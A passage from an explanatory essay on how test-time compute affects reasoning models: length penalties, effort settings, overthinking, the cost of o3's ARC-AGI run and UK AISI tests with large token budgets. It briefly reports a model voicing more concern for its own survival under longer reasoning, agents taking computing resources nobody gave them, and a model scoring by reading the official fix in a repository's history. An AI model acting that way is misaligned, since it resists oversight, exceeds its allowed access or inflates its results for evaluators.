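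### Putting a price on tokens

Removing the division by length takes away a subsidy for long wrong answers, but the tokens themselves remain free. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and a similar correction called DAPO as only partial remedies for models that write more than they need to. A developer who wants shorter reasoning can go further and charge for length:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ · (number of tokens)

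If λ is 0.00001, an extra 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. Training then favours the longer answer only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than ten percentage points. A higher λ teaches the model to use fewer tokens, but may also teach it to stop before solving hard problems.

Developers now use several versions of this idea. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, penalises attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a penalty per token and a continuously variable effort value, so one model learned to work at many levels of effort. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models under different length penalties and then trained a single model to imitate them.

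These penalties do not guarantee that a model will judge better when to think. They reward shorter or longer answers on average across problems. Sun and colleagues point out that such training does not ensure that a higher effort setting will do at least as well as a lower one on any particular problem.

### What decides when the thinking stops

A model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit in the software that runs it. The end marker is a token like any other, so training affects when it appears. R1 learned to adjust the length of its output to the problem. It uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the competition problems, with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning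 training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens per answer. Taking a vote among 16 of its answers barely improved that result, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1.

The length limit in training also affects the model, as the jump at step 8,200 suggests. A model has not practiced using chains longer than any it wrote during training. Whether it can benefit from them is a separate question, which the UK AI Security Institute has tested.

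Users now have some control over how long a model thinks through an effort setting, typically low, medium or high. The same setting can work in different ways. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss learned to respond to an effort keyword in its instructions, while the software running Alibaba's Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out. Whoever runs the model can also impose a hard cap. DeepSeek capped R1 at 32,768 tokens per answer in its tests. Sun and colleagues allowed their agents $5 per software task and counted successes that cost more as failures.

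In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used software to control how long the model thinks. Their method, "budget forcing", either cuts the thinking short or keeps the model from ending it. They judged such methods partly by the slope of accuracy against thinking tokens and partly by control, meaning how often a run stayed within the limits they had set. Their model reached 57% on AIME 2024 with 7,320 thinking tokens. None of the methods they studied kept improving indefinitely. Either the gains flattened out, the model failed to keep to the budget, or the text grew longer than the model could handle at once.

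### Where more thinking makes answers worse

Longer thinking wastes money when it leaves accuracy unchanged, and it can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to show this drop. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, got nearly all of these right with little or no thinking and about 85% to 90% with long thinking. The models' chains of thought often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant statements, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

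Gema and colleagues asked for a particular thinking budget in some tests. In others, they let the model choose how long to think and ranked five answers to each question by length. When R1 chose for itself and faced five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget, which suggests that many of its long answers were long because they had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is better evidence that the extra thinking lowered accuracy.

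The effect was not universal. OpenAI's o3 did better with a larger budget when the distractions were program code, and models stayed highly accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they thought. When predicting students' grades, models relied more on plausible but irrelevant factors as they thought longer, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer, although the test recorded only its written answers to questions. Bostrom lists self-preservation as an instrumental goal.

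Sun and colleagues looked at more ordinary work. They ran eight recent models at different effort settings on mathematics, science, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
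| Terminal-Bench | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Going from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, Sol gained five tasks and lost eight. Such losses can occur by chance, even if the extra thinking does no harm. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, one run at each will show a "loss" 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran another set of software tasks four times at each setting and found losses at about the rate expected from chance. A buyer still cannot count on a model to solve every task at higher effort that it solved at a lower setting.

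In the original SWE-Bench Pro test, the files given to the agent could include the project's history, which contained the official repair. Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. The measurement is rough because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent gain from more thinking seems to have come from searching for the answer.

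On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, its highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest, even though the extra effort could not help. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works more like a multiplier on all computation than like a budget the model can leave unspent. Part of the extra computation went to checking. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

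A simple procedure avoids much of the waste. It starts at the lowest setting, checks the result, and retries at the highest setting only if the first attempt fails. For every model and test, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, with a median saving of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. The comparison slightly favors the procedure, which gets a second attempt. The procedure also needs a reliable checker, which Sun and colleagues had because they were running benchmarks.

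In other tests, the effect of longer thinking depended on the task and the model. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical mechanisms, high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Long thinking may be poorly suited to tasks that require acting in real time. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models played the video game League of Legends, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort and six at high, although the test could not show whether delay was the cause. Low effort also does not always save tokens. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,600 tokens per solved task at every effort setting, counting those from failed attempts.

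### Size and thrift

One might expect better models to need fewer tokens. DeepSeek provided a way to test this by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. These R1-Distill models had no reinforcement learning of their own and learned to write long chains by imitation. In the four based on Alibaba's Qwen models, AIME accuracy rose with size, but by less at each step:

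| Parameters | AIME 2024, one answer |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated ability and token efficiency separately for the R1-Distill family. Larger models could solve harder problems but were not correspondingly more efficient. One explanation it offers is that training rewards correctness but does not explicitly reward using fewer tokens.

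*When2Think* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found that the smaller of two Olmo-3 models used more tokens than the larger but got fewer answers right, with a similar trend among the R1-Distill models. Both findings could be true. A weak model may use more tokens on a given test because more of the questions are hard for it, without being less efficient on problems that suit its ability. *When2Think* also found that reinforcement learning increased token use in models of the same size for only modest gains in accuracy, which fits the idea that this stage of training strengthens the habit of thinking longer.

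### A habit of using tokens

The R1-Zero run produced a limited appetite for compute, a learned habit of using tokens within one task. During training, the model could only write text. R1 could not use even a calculator or a search engine. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, and no answer R1-Zero wrote could have raised its token limit or added another chip. DeepSeek raised the limit and owned or rented the chips.

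Overthinking also suggests that long reasoning is a trained habit rather than an instrumental goal. An agent that pursued compute as an instrumental goal would have no reason to keep thinking when this makes its answer worse. Claude Opus 4 did so with the apple and the orange. A habit that helped on average in training can carry over to questions where it does harm. Developers can also weaken the habit by changing a term in the reward, and users can reduce it with a setting.

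This evidence comes mainly from models that could use more compute only by writing more text. Developers now train agents that can run programs and use other computers, so training can reinforce a much wider range of behaviour. Some agents have taken computing resources that nobody gave them.

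## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI and what its most expensive run bought

In December 2024, OpenAI had its new model o3 try each of 100 small ARC-AGI puzzles 1,024 times. The attempts at each puzzle produced about 57 million tokens, which would have cost $4,560 per puzzle at later prices. People solve the same puzzles for about $5 each. R1 learned from its training how many tokens to use, but in this run OpenAI chose the number of attempts, and o3 could not add more.

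### What the puzzles ask

An ARC-AGI puzzle starts with pairs of small coloured grids, usually about three. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids contain short red lines, and the solver must draw a light-blue diamond symmetrically around each line. François Chollet, the AI researcher who published the first 1,000 puzzles in 2019, designed them to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. A solver has two tries and gets no credit for a nearly correct grid, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the test.

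Most people do well on these puzzles. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and workers on the website Mechanical Turk averaged 77% on a public set. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle solved. Vahdati and colleagues estimate a cost of only 30 to 60 cents, based on one or two minutes of work at median wages. Both figures are far below the cost of o3's largest run.

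### Six attempts and 1,024

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to a company's servers when it tests that company's model. OpenAI asked for two settings, one with six samples (complete attempts) per puzzle and one with 1,024.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
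| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle, at the prices ARC Prize now uses | $26 | $4,560 |

Samples averaged about the same number of tokens at both settings. Six samples on each of 100 puzzles make 600 samples, and 33.5 million tokens divided by 600 is about 55,800. At the higher setting, 5.7 billion tokens divided by 102,400 samples is about 55,700. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, a clear case of parallel scaling. A puzzle took only about 11 times as long with 171 times as many samples, presumably because many of the attempts ran side by side on different chips.

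OpenAI did not say how it chose among the attempts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood that the system submitted the most common answer. She also explained that the scores are not whole numbers because some puzzles have more than one grid to complete.

ARC Prize ran the same two settings on 400 public puzzles, where o3 scored 82.8% and 91.5%. Samples averaged about 46,000 tokens at the lower setting and 23,000 at the higher one, a difference that ARC Prize does not explain. o3 still had not solved about 9% of the public puzzles after 1,024 samples, although people find them straightforward.

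Two facts about the model limit what one can conclude from these scores. OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. The test puzzles were different but had the same format, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The model was also a preview, and OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025.

### Three prices for the same tokens

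OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. It has made three such estimates, all using the same token count.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 |

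The second estimate used the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told the news site TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much test-time compute o3 had used, though still a stand-in. The third estimate uses the price of o3-pro, a version of o3 that OpenAI began selling in 2025.

All three are estimates of what a customer would have paid, which may be far from what the run cost OpenAI. The ratio between the two settings is more reliable. ARC Prize reports that the higher setting used 172 times the compute of the lower one, and the token counts give a ratio of 170. The same model generated both sets of tokens, in samples of the same average length, so any error in the price per token changes both costs by the same proportion and doesn't affect the ratio.

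### What 11.8 points cost

Multiplying the compute by 172 raised the score on the semi-private set by 11.8 percentage points. If the score followed a straight line on a logarithmic axis between the two settings, its slope was

b = 11.8 / log₁₀ 172 ≈ 5.3 points per tenfold increase

This is close to o1's gain on the AIME mathematics exam, where voting added about five points per tenfold increase in samples. On the public puzzles, where the number of tokens rose 86-fold, o3 gained about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

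The marginal cost per solved task is the extra money spent divided by the number of extra tasks solved. For the 100 semi-private puzzles, it was

($456,000 − $2,680) / 11.8 ≈ $38,400

The average cost is much lower, at about $5,200 for each of the 87.5 puzzles solved, but o3 could solve most of those with six samples. At March 2025 prices, the marginal cost would have been nearly $290,000. Even at the current estimate, the money spent on one more solved puzzle would have paid people to attempt about 7,700 puzzles.

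OpenAI's most expensive run produced a record score and evidence that o3 could still improve with a much larger compute budget. ARC Prize also concluded that more compute improved o3's performance, though only up to the level it had tested. Nobody needed the answers to the puzzles, so the run was mostly valuable as a demonstration, and the marginal cost doesn't show whether OpenAI spent its money well.

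Two points also do not establish the shape of a curve, because many different curves fit them. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, majority voting stopped helping somewhere between 100 and several hundred samples. If o3 had already reached 87.5% at 100 samples, the run would have cost about $445 per puzzle and about $3,500 per extra puzzle solved, and the other 924 samples would have added nothing. The score could equally have still been rising at 1,024 samples. Mitchell adds that 100 puzzles are too few for strong conclusions.

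Vahdati and colleagues report a much steeper slope, about 15 points per tenfold increase in cost. They fitted it across different systems, so it mixes the effect of spending more with the effect of using a better system. A buyer deciding whether to pay for more samples from a model they already have needs the slope for that model. If o3 had continued to gain 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost, reaching 100% would have cost about $1 million per puzzle.

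### Search or repetition

Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, called the result a breakthrough and a change in kind. On his account, an ordinary language model learns millions of small procedures from its training text and answers a question by retrieving the one that fits, so it fails when a puzzle needs a new one. Chollet suggested that o3 puts together new procedures by searching through possible chains of thought, each in effect a program written in plain language, while a second model rates how promising they are. He compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree of possible moves.

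Chollet acknowledged that this was speculation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the comparison with tree search was misguided and suspected that o3 was a single language model generating text in the usual way. Mitchell, who reports the disagreement, did not know who was right.

Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens o3 used per puzzle to the enormous number of paths a search must explore, including dead ends. But those tokens came from 1,024 attempts of ordinary length, about 56,000 tokens each, and the model needed only six such attempts per puzzle to score 75.7%. If o3 did search in a cleverer way than by making repeated attempts, it must have done so within each attempt, unless OpenAI left part of the work out of the token count.

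Ord, who had already described exponentially rising costs as a signature of brute force, was less impressed. In a thread on X, Ord (2025) calculated that o3 had written about 137 pages per attempt and 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve these puzzles in about four minutes. Ord acknowledged that the run had achieved something, but wrote that this was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

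Ord also used the price revision of March 2025 to argue that o3 was hardly an advance on o1. On ARC Prize's first chart, o3 scored well above the trend of the o1 models at a given cost. After the cost estimate rose tenfold, o3 was barely above the trend, and its training on ARC puzzles could explain the remaining gap. This argument became much weaker in December 2025, when the estimate fell back to within about a third of the original, though the point about training still stands.

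Mitchell at first called the run brute force too, but then withdrew the term in favor of "heuristic search". A brute-force search tries possibilities blindly, whereas a heuristic search is guided, in o3's case by what the model had learned about which lines of thought were likely to work. Mitchell worried more about whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. A program that learned the video game Breakout had once done much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and similar variations on ARC puzzles might have exposed the same weakness in o3.

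Chollet and Ord are each most persuasive about a different part of the result. GPT-4o had scored in the single digits, and o3 reached 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, so the model itself must have improved a great deal, even if practice on the format helped. The last 11.8 points came from repeated sampling. A high score was also less remarkable by then than it sounds, because the combined answers of a large group of cheap competition programs could reach 81% on ARC Prize's private puzzles.

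### The same score for less money

The o3 that customers could use from April 2025 differed from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained the new model directly on the puzzles, had adapted it for chat, and gave it less test-time compute. The new model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because requests failed or ran out of time. It got 82% of those 37 right, but answers that came back sooner were more often correct, so that figure probably overstates how well it would have done on all 100.

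By June, the released o3 had a full result at high effort, scoring 60.8% at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. This was 15 points below the preview's score with six samples, at about a fiftieth of the cost by current estimates. The more expensive o3-pro did no better, scoring 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle.

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat the preview's best score, reaching 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025) in *GPT-5.2*, ARC Prize calculated that this was about 390 times as efficient as the preview a year earlier. That factor depends on the estimated cost of the preview, and would have been nearly 3,000 at March 2025 prices.

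Vahdati and colleagues think the cost fell mostly because of fewer parallel samples, not a better way of reasoning. The prices support the claim about fewer samples. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 bought at most about 69,000 tokens. The preview used 57 million tokens across 1,024 attempts, so 69,000 is little more than it used in one attempt.

The second half does not follow. Cutting the preview from 1,024 samples to six had lowered its score to 75.7%, and a single sample would probably have done worse. GPT-5.2 Pro must have made much better attempts to reach 90.5% with so few tokens. The improvement may have come partly from training on similar puzzles, which Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot separate from better reasoning. In either case, GPT-5.2 Pro needed far less computation to answer than the preview did.

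Costs kept falling.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | December 2025 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Mid-2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

The figures for Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In about a year and a half, the cost of matching the o3 preview's best score fell by a factor of about 6,800, to well below the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people and close to the lower wage-based estimate.

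More thinking still raised the score by a few points. At its maximum setting, Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% at $2.33 per puzzle. Each extra puzzle solved through more thinking cost about $37, roughly a thousandth of what it had cost with the preview. Most of the gain came by the high effort setting, and going from high to maximum added only half a point, at about $260 per extra puzzle solved.

More spending can now improve scores on these puzzles very little. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores without costs, ten of the entries from June to November 2026 have the same ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. They come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

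### Harder puzzles

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine more steps, and its designers tried to make brute-force search ineffective. The released o3 scored under 3% at low and medium effort. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% for $15.72 per puzzle in December 2025, and early in 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% for $13.62. By mid-2026, Opus 4.8 had scored 72.1% for $2.74. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had the best score in November, 95.8%.

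ARC Prize's annual competition is a stricter test of efficiency, because entries run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. The winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives a compute limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If a similar limit applied to the 2026 winner, nearly all of the improvement must have come from better methods and more preparation. Preparation also takes compute, which the cost per puzzle doesn't include. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

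ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with short video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of each run on the semi-private games:

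| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, every increase in effort made the run cheaper. With the standard harness, the maximum setting had the highest score and the lowest cost. ARC Prize does not explain the pattern, but a likely reason is that each move in a game requires another request to the model. A model that thinks for longer before it moves may need fewer moves, and so use fewer tokens in total. A higher effort setting can therefore reduce total compute, which is hard to see on a test where the model gives only one answer.

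Memory made a bigger difference than effort. The adapter mainly lets the model keep reasoning it has already done, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the software. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it had to redo less reasoning.

People are probably still cheaper at these games. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Its published costs for Astra cover whole runs, so they can't be compared directly with the cost per game for people. Vahdati and colleagues expected the full benchmark to have a little over 150 games. If the semi-private set had contained 150, Astra's best run would have cost about $125 per game, and more if the set had been smaller.

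In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. ARC-AGI can no longer measure how much a larger budget would improve the results of the best models at their best settings. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027.

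## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens

o3 used 57 million tokens on a small ARC-AGI puzzle by attempting it over and over. On longer tasks, such as repairing software or attacking a computer network, an agent can use its tokens to run a command, read the result and change its plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far additional compute keeps improving results on such tasks.

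### How the tests worked

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them took five tests: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria). The other two tests, both in cybersecurity, reused earlier AISI data. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent looks for a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a system. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps.

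AISI gave the models far more room than testers usually do, in three ways.

1. The budget for one run was between 5 million tokens, on Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 million, on The Last Ones.
2. When the text a model was working from passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. This is called compaction. Without it, a long run would exceed the amount of text the model can read at once.
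3. On the five main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The software ended the run early if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

Each model tried every task in the main tests five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. In the runs without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved and an invitation to improve it or try something different.

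These budgets count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. An agent rereads its working text before each action, so 500 actions with 100,000 tokens of working text use 50 million tokens, even if the agent writes very little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost is low partly because most of the tokens are read, and companies charge much less for reading than for writing. o3, by contrast, had written nearly all of its 57 million tokens.

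### Where the scores kept rising

McFadyen and colleagues compared each test's usual budget with their own larger one. Dividing the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets gives a rough slope, comparable to those for o1 and o3.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
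| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small only because the token budget hardly grew. All six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off by 16 million, after considerable gains at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

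On the capture-the-flag tasks, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The scoring method somewhat overstates the models' performance. A run counted as a success from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so no curve could go down. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

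### Why checking makes compute useful

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. As an illustration, an agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing the task. If it can tell when a step has failed, it knows which steps to repeat. Retrying each failed step once raises its chance of success at each step to 99% and its chance of completing the task to 90%, for about 10% more work.

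The results on feedback partly fit this account. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether an answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, where models could run code, this feedback had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the models were already getting information from their tools. But feedback did help on SWE-Bench Pro, which also has tools, and did not clearly help on HealthBench, which has none. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may depend on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks, or that the automatic grader may be at fault.

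Many runs ended before the model had used up its tokens. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every test except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, even though the software kept prompting it. Bostrom's doubting machine would have used the remaining budget for more checks. On Terminal-Bench, where there is more to try, about a third of runs without feedback used up their 10 million tokens.

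### Longer tasks need more tokens

A task that takes a person longer also takes an agent more tokens. AISI compared the two for 78 of its capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, using the cheapest successful run by any model on each task. The relationship was roughly

T = c · hᵅ

where T is the number of tokens, h the time a skilled person needs, c a constant, and α between about 0.7 and 1.0. When the human time doubles, the tokens therefore rise by a factor of between 1.6 and 2. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* found a power law too, on arithmetic and algorithmic problems, between the size of a problem and the length of a model's answer.

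The straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore also come from differences in task length, besides the differences in difficulty that produce it with repeated guessing. If a test has about as many tasks that take one to ten hours as tasks that take ten to a hundred, each tenfold increase in the token budget makes a similar number of additional tasks feasible.

AISI illustrates the rule with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one that takes millions, and a week-long one that takes billions. These round numbers rise faster than the formula implies. With α at 1, a 40-hour task needs only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million.

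The true exponent may also be higher for long tasks, because the comparison includes only tasks that some model solved within its budget. Long tasks that needed more tokens than AISI or METR allowed are missing from the data, so the long tasks that remain are the ones that happened to need fewer tokens.

### Larger tasks or more compute per task

An exponent of 1 or less means that the tokens needed per hour of human work stay the same or fall as tasks get longer. Redwood Research had this kind of growth in mind when it argued that a rising bill can simply reflect larger tasks. In its view, every model has a range in which doubling the length of the task roughly doubles the cost, as it would for a person, and a better model extends that range. Beyond it, the model is near the limit of its ability, and each further doubling raises the cost more steeply. Redwood Research guesses that each of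 these doublings might multiply the cost by about eight where answers are easy to check.

AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured by how long they would take a human, that the best models could complete with an 80% success rate. These were about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours long with 50 million. The budget grew 20-fold while task length grew sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work rose nearly threefold, from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. By this rough measure, longer tasks accounted for more of the growth in the budget than the increase in tokens per hour did.

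Each doubling of task length took about three times the token budget. That is above Redwood Research's low range and below its guess of eight times. The estimate is rough because the budgets are upper limits and many runs used fewer tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens per solved task than older ones on four of six tests, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. More of the progress came from solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, than from using fewer tokens. A commenter on Redwood Research's post objected that the cost per hour of human work can still rise from one model to the next, even at each model's most efficient level of spending. If that happened generally, it would be the worrying kind of growth, even if no one pushed a model past its cheap range.

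### Rebuilding programs with a billion tokens

The largest budgets in these tests are for *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR. In each task, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times. To succeed, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including tests the model has never seen, which make up about a third of the total.

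This setting is close to ideal for returns to compute. The work is long, and a model can use the original program to answer almost any question about what the new one should do. A tool also runs the visible tests on unfinished code, so the model can see its progress.

Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for most programs in its first study and now allows 10 billion on its public leaderboard. AISI cites a run in which a model used up to a billion tokens and got further than any earlier model on work that would take an engineer weeks. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It failed one test out of 2,001. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the model cost 0.4% to 3% as much. By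 Redwood Research's standard, a bill of this size is not a concern.

One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, but no model had solved any of the largest programs when the results came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Epoch AI and METR's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar.

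The programs are open source, so some of their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they apparently had. Memorisation may have raised the scores, but it does not seem to explain most of the results.

### Going beyond the compute used in training

R1-Zero's training cut off every answer at 65,536 tokens or fewer. A model trained with such a limit might make good use of a million tokens, or it might gain nothing after the first 65,536. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the first possibility compute extrapolation, meaning that performance keeps improving with more compute per task than the model used in training.

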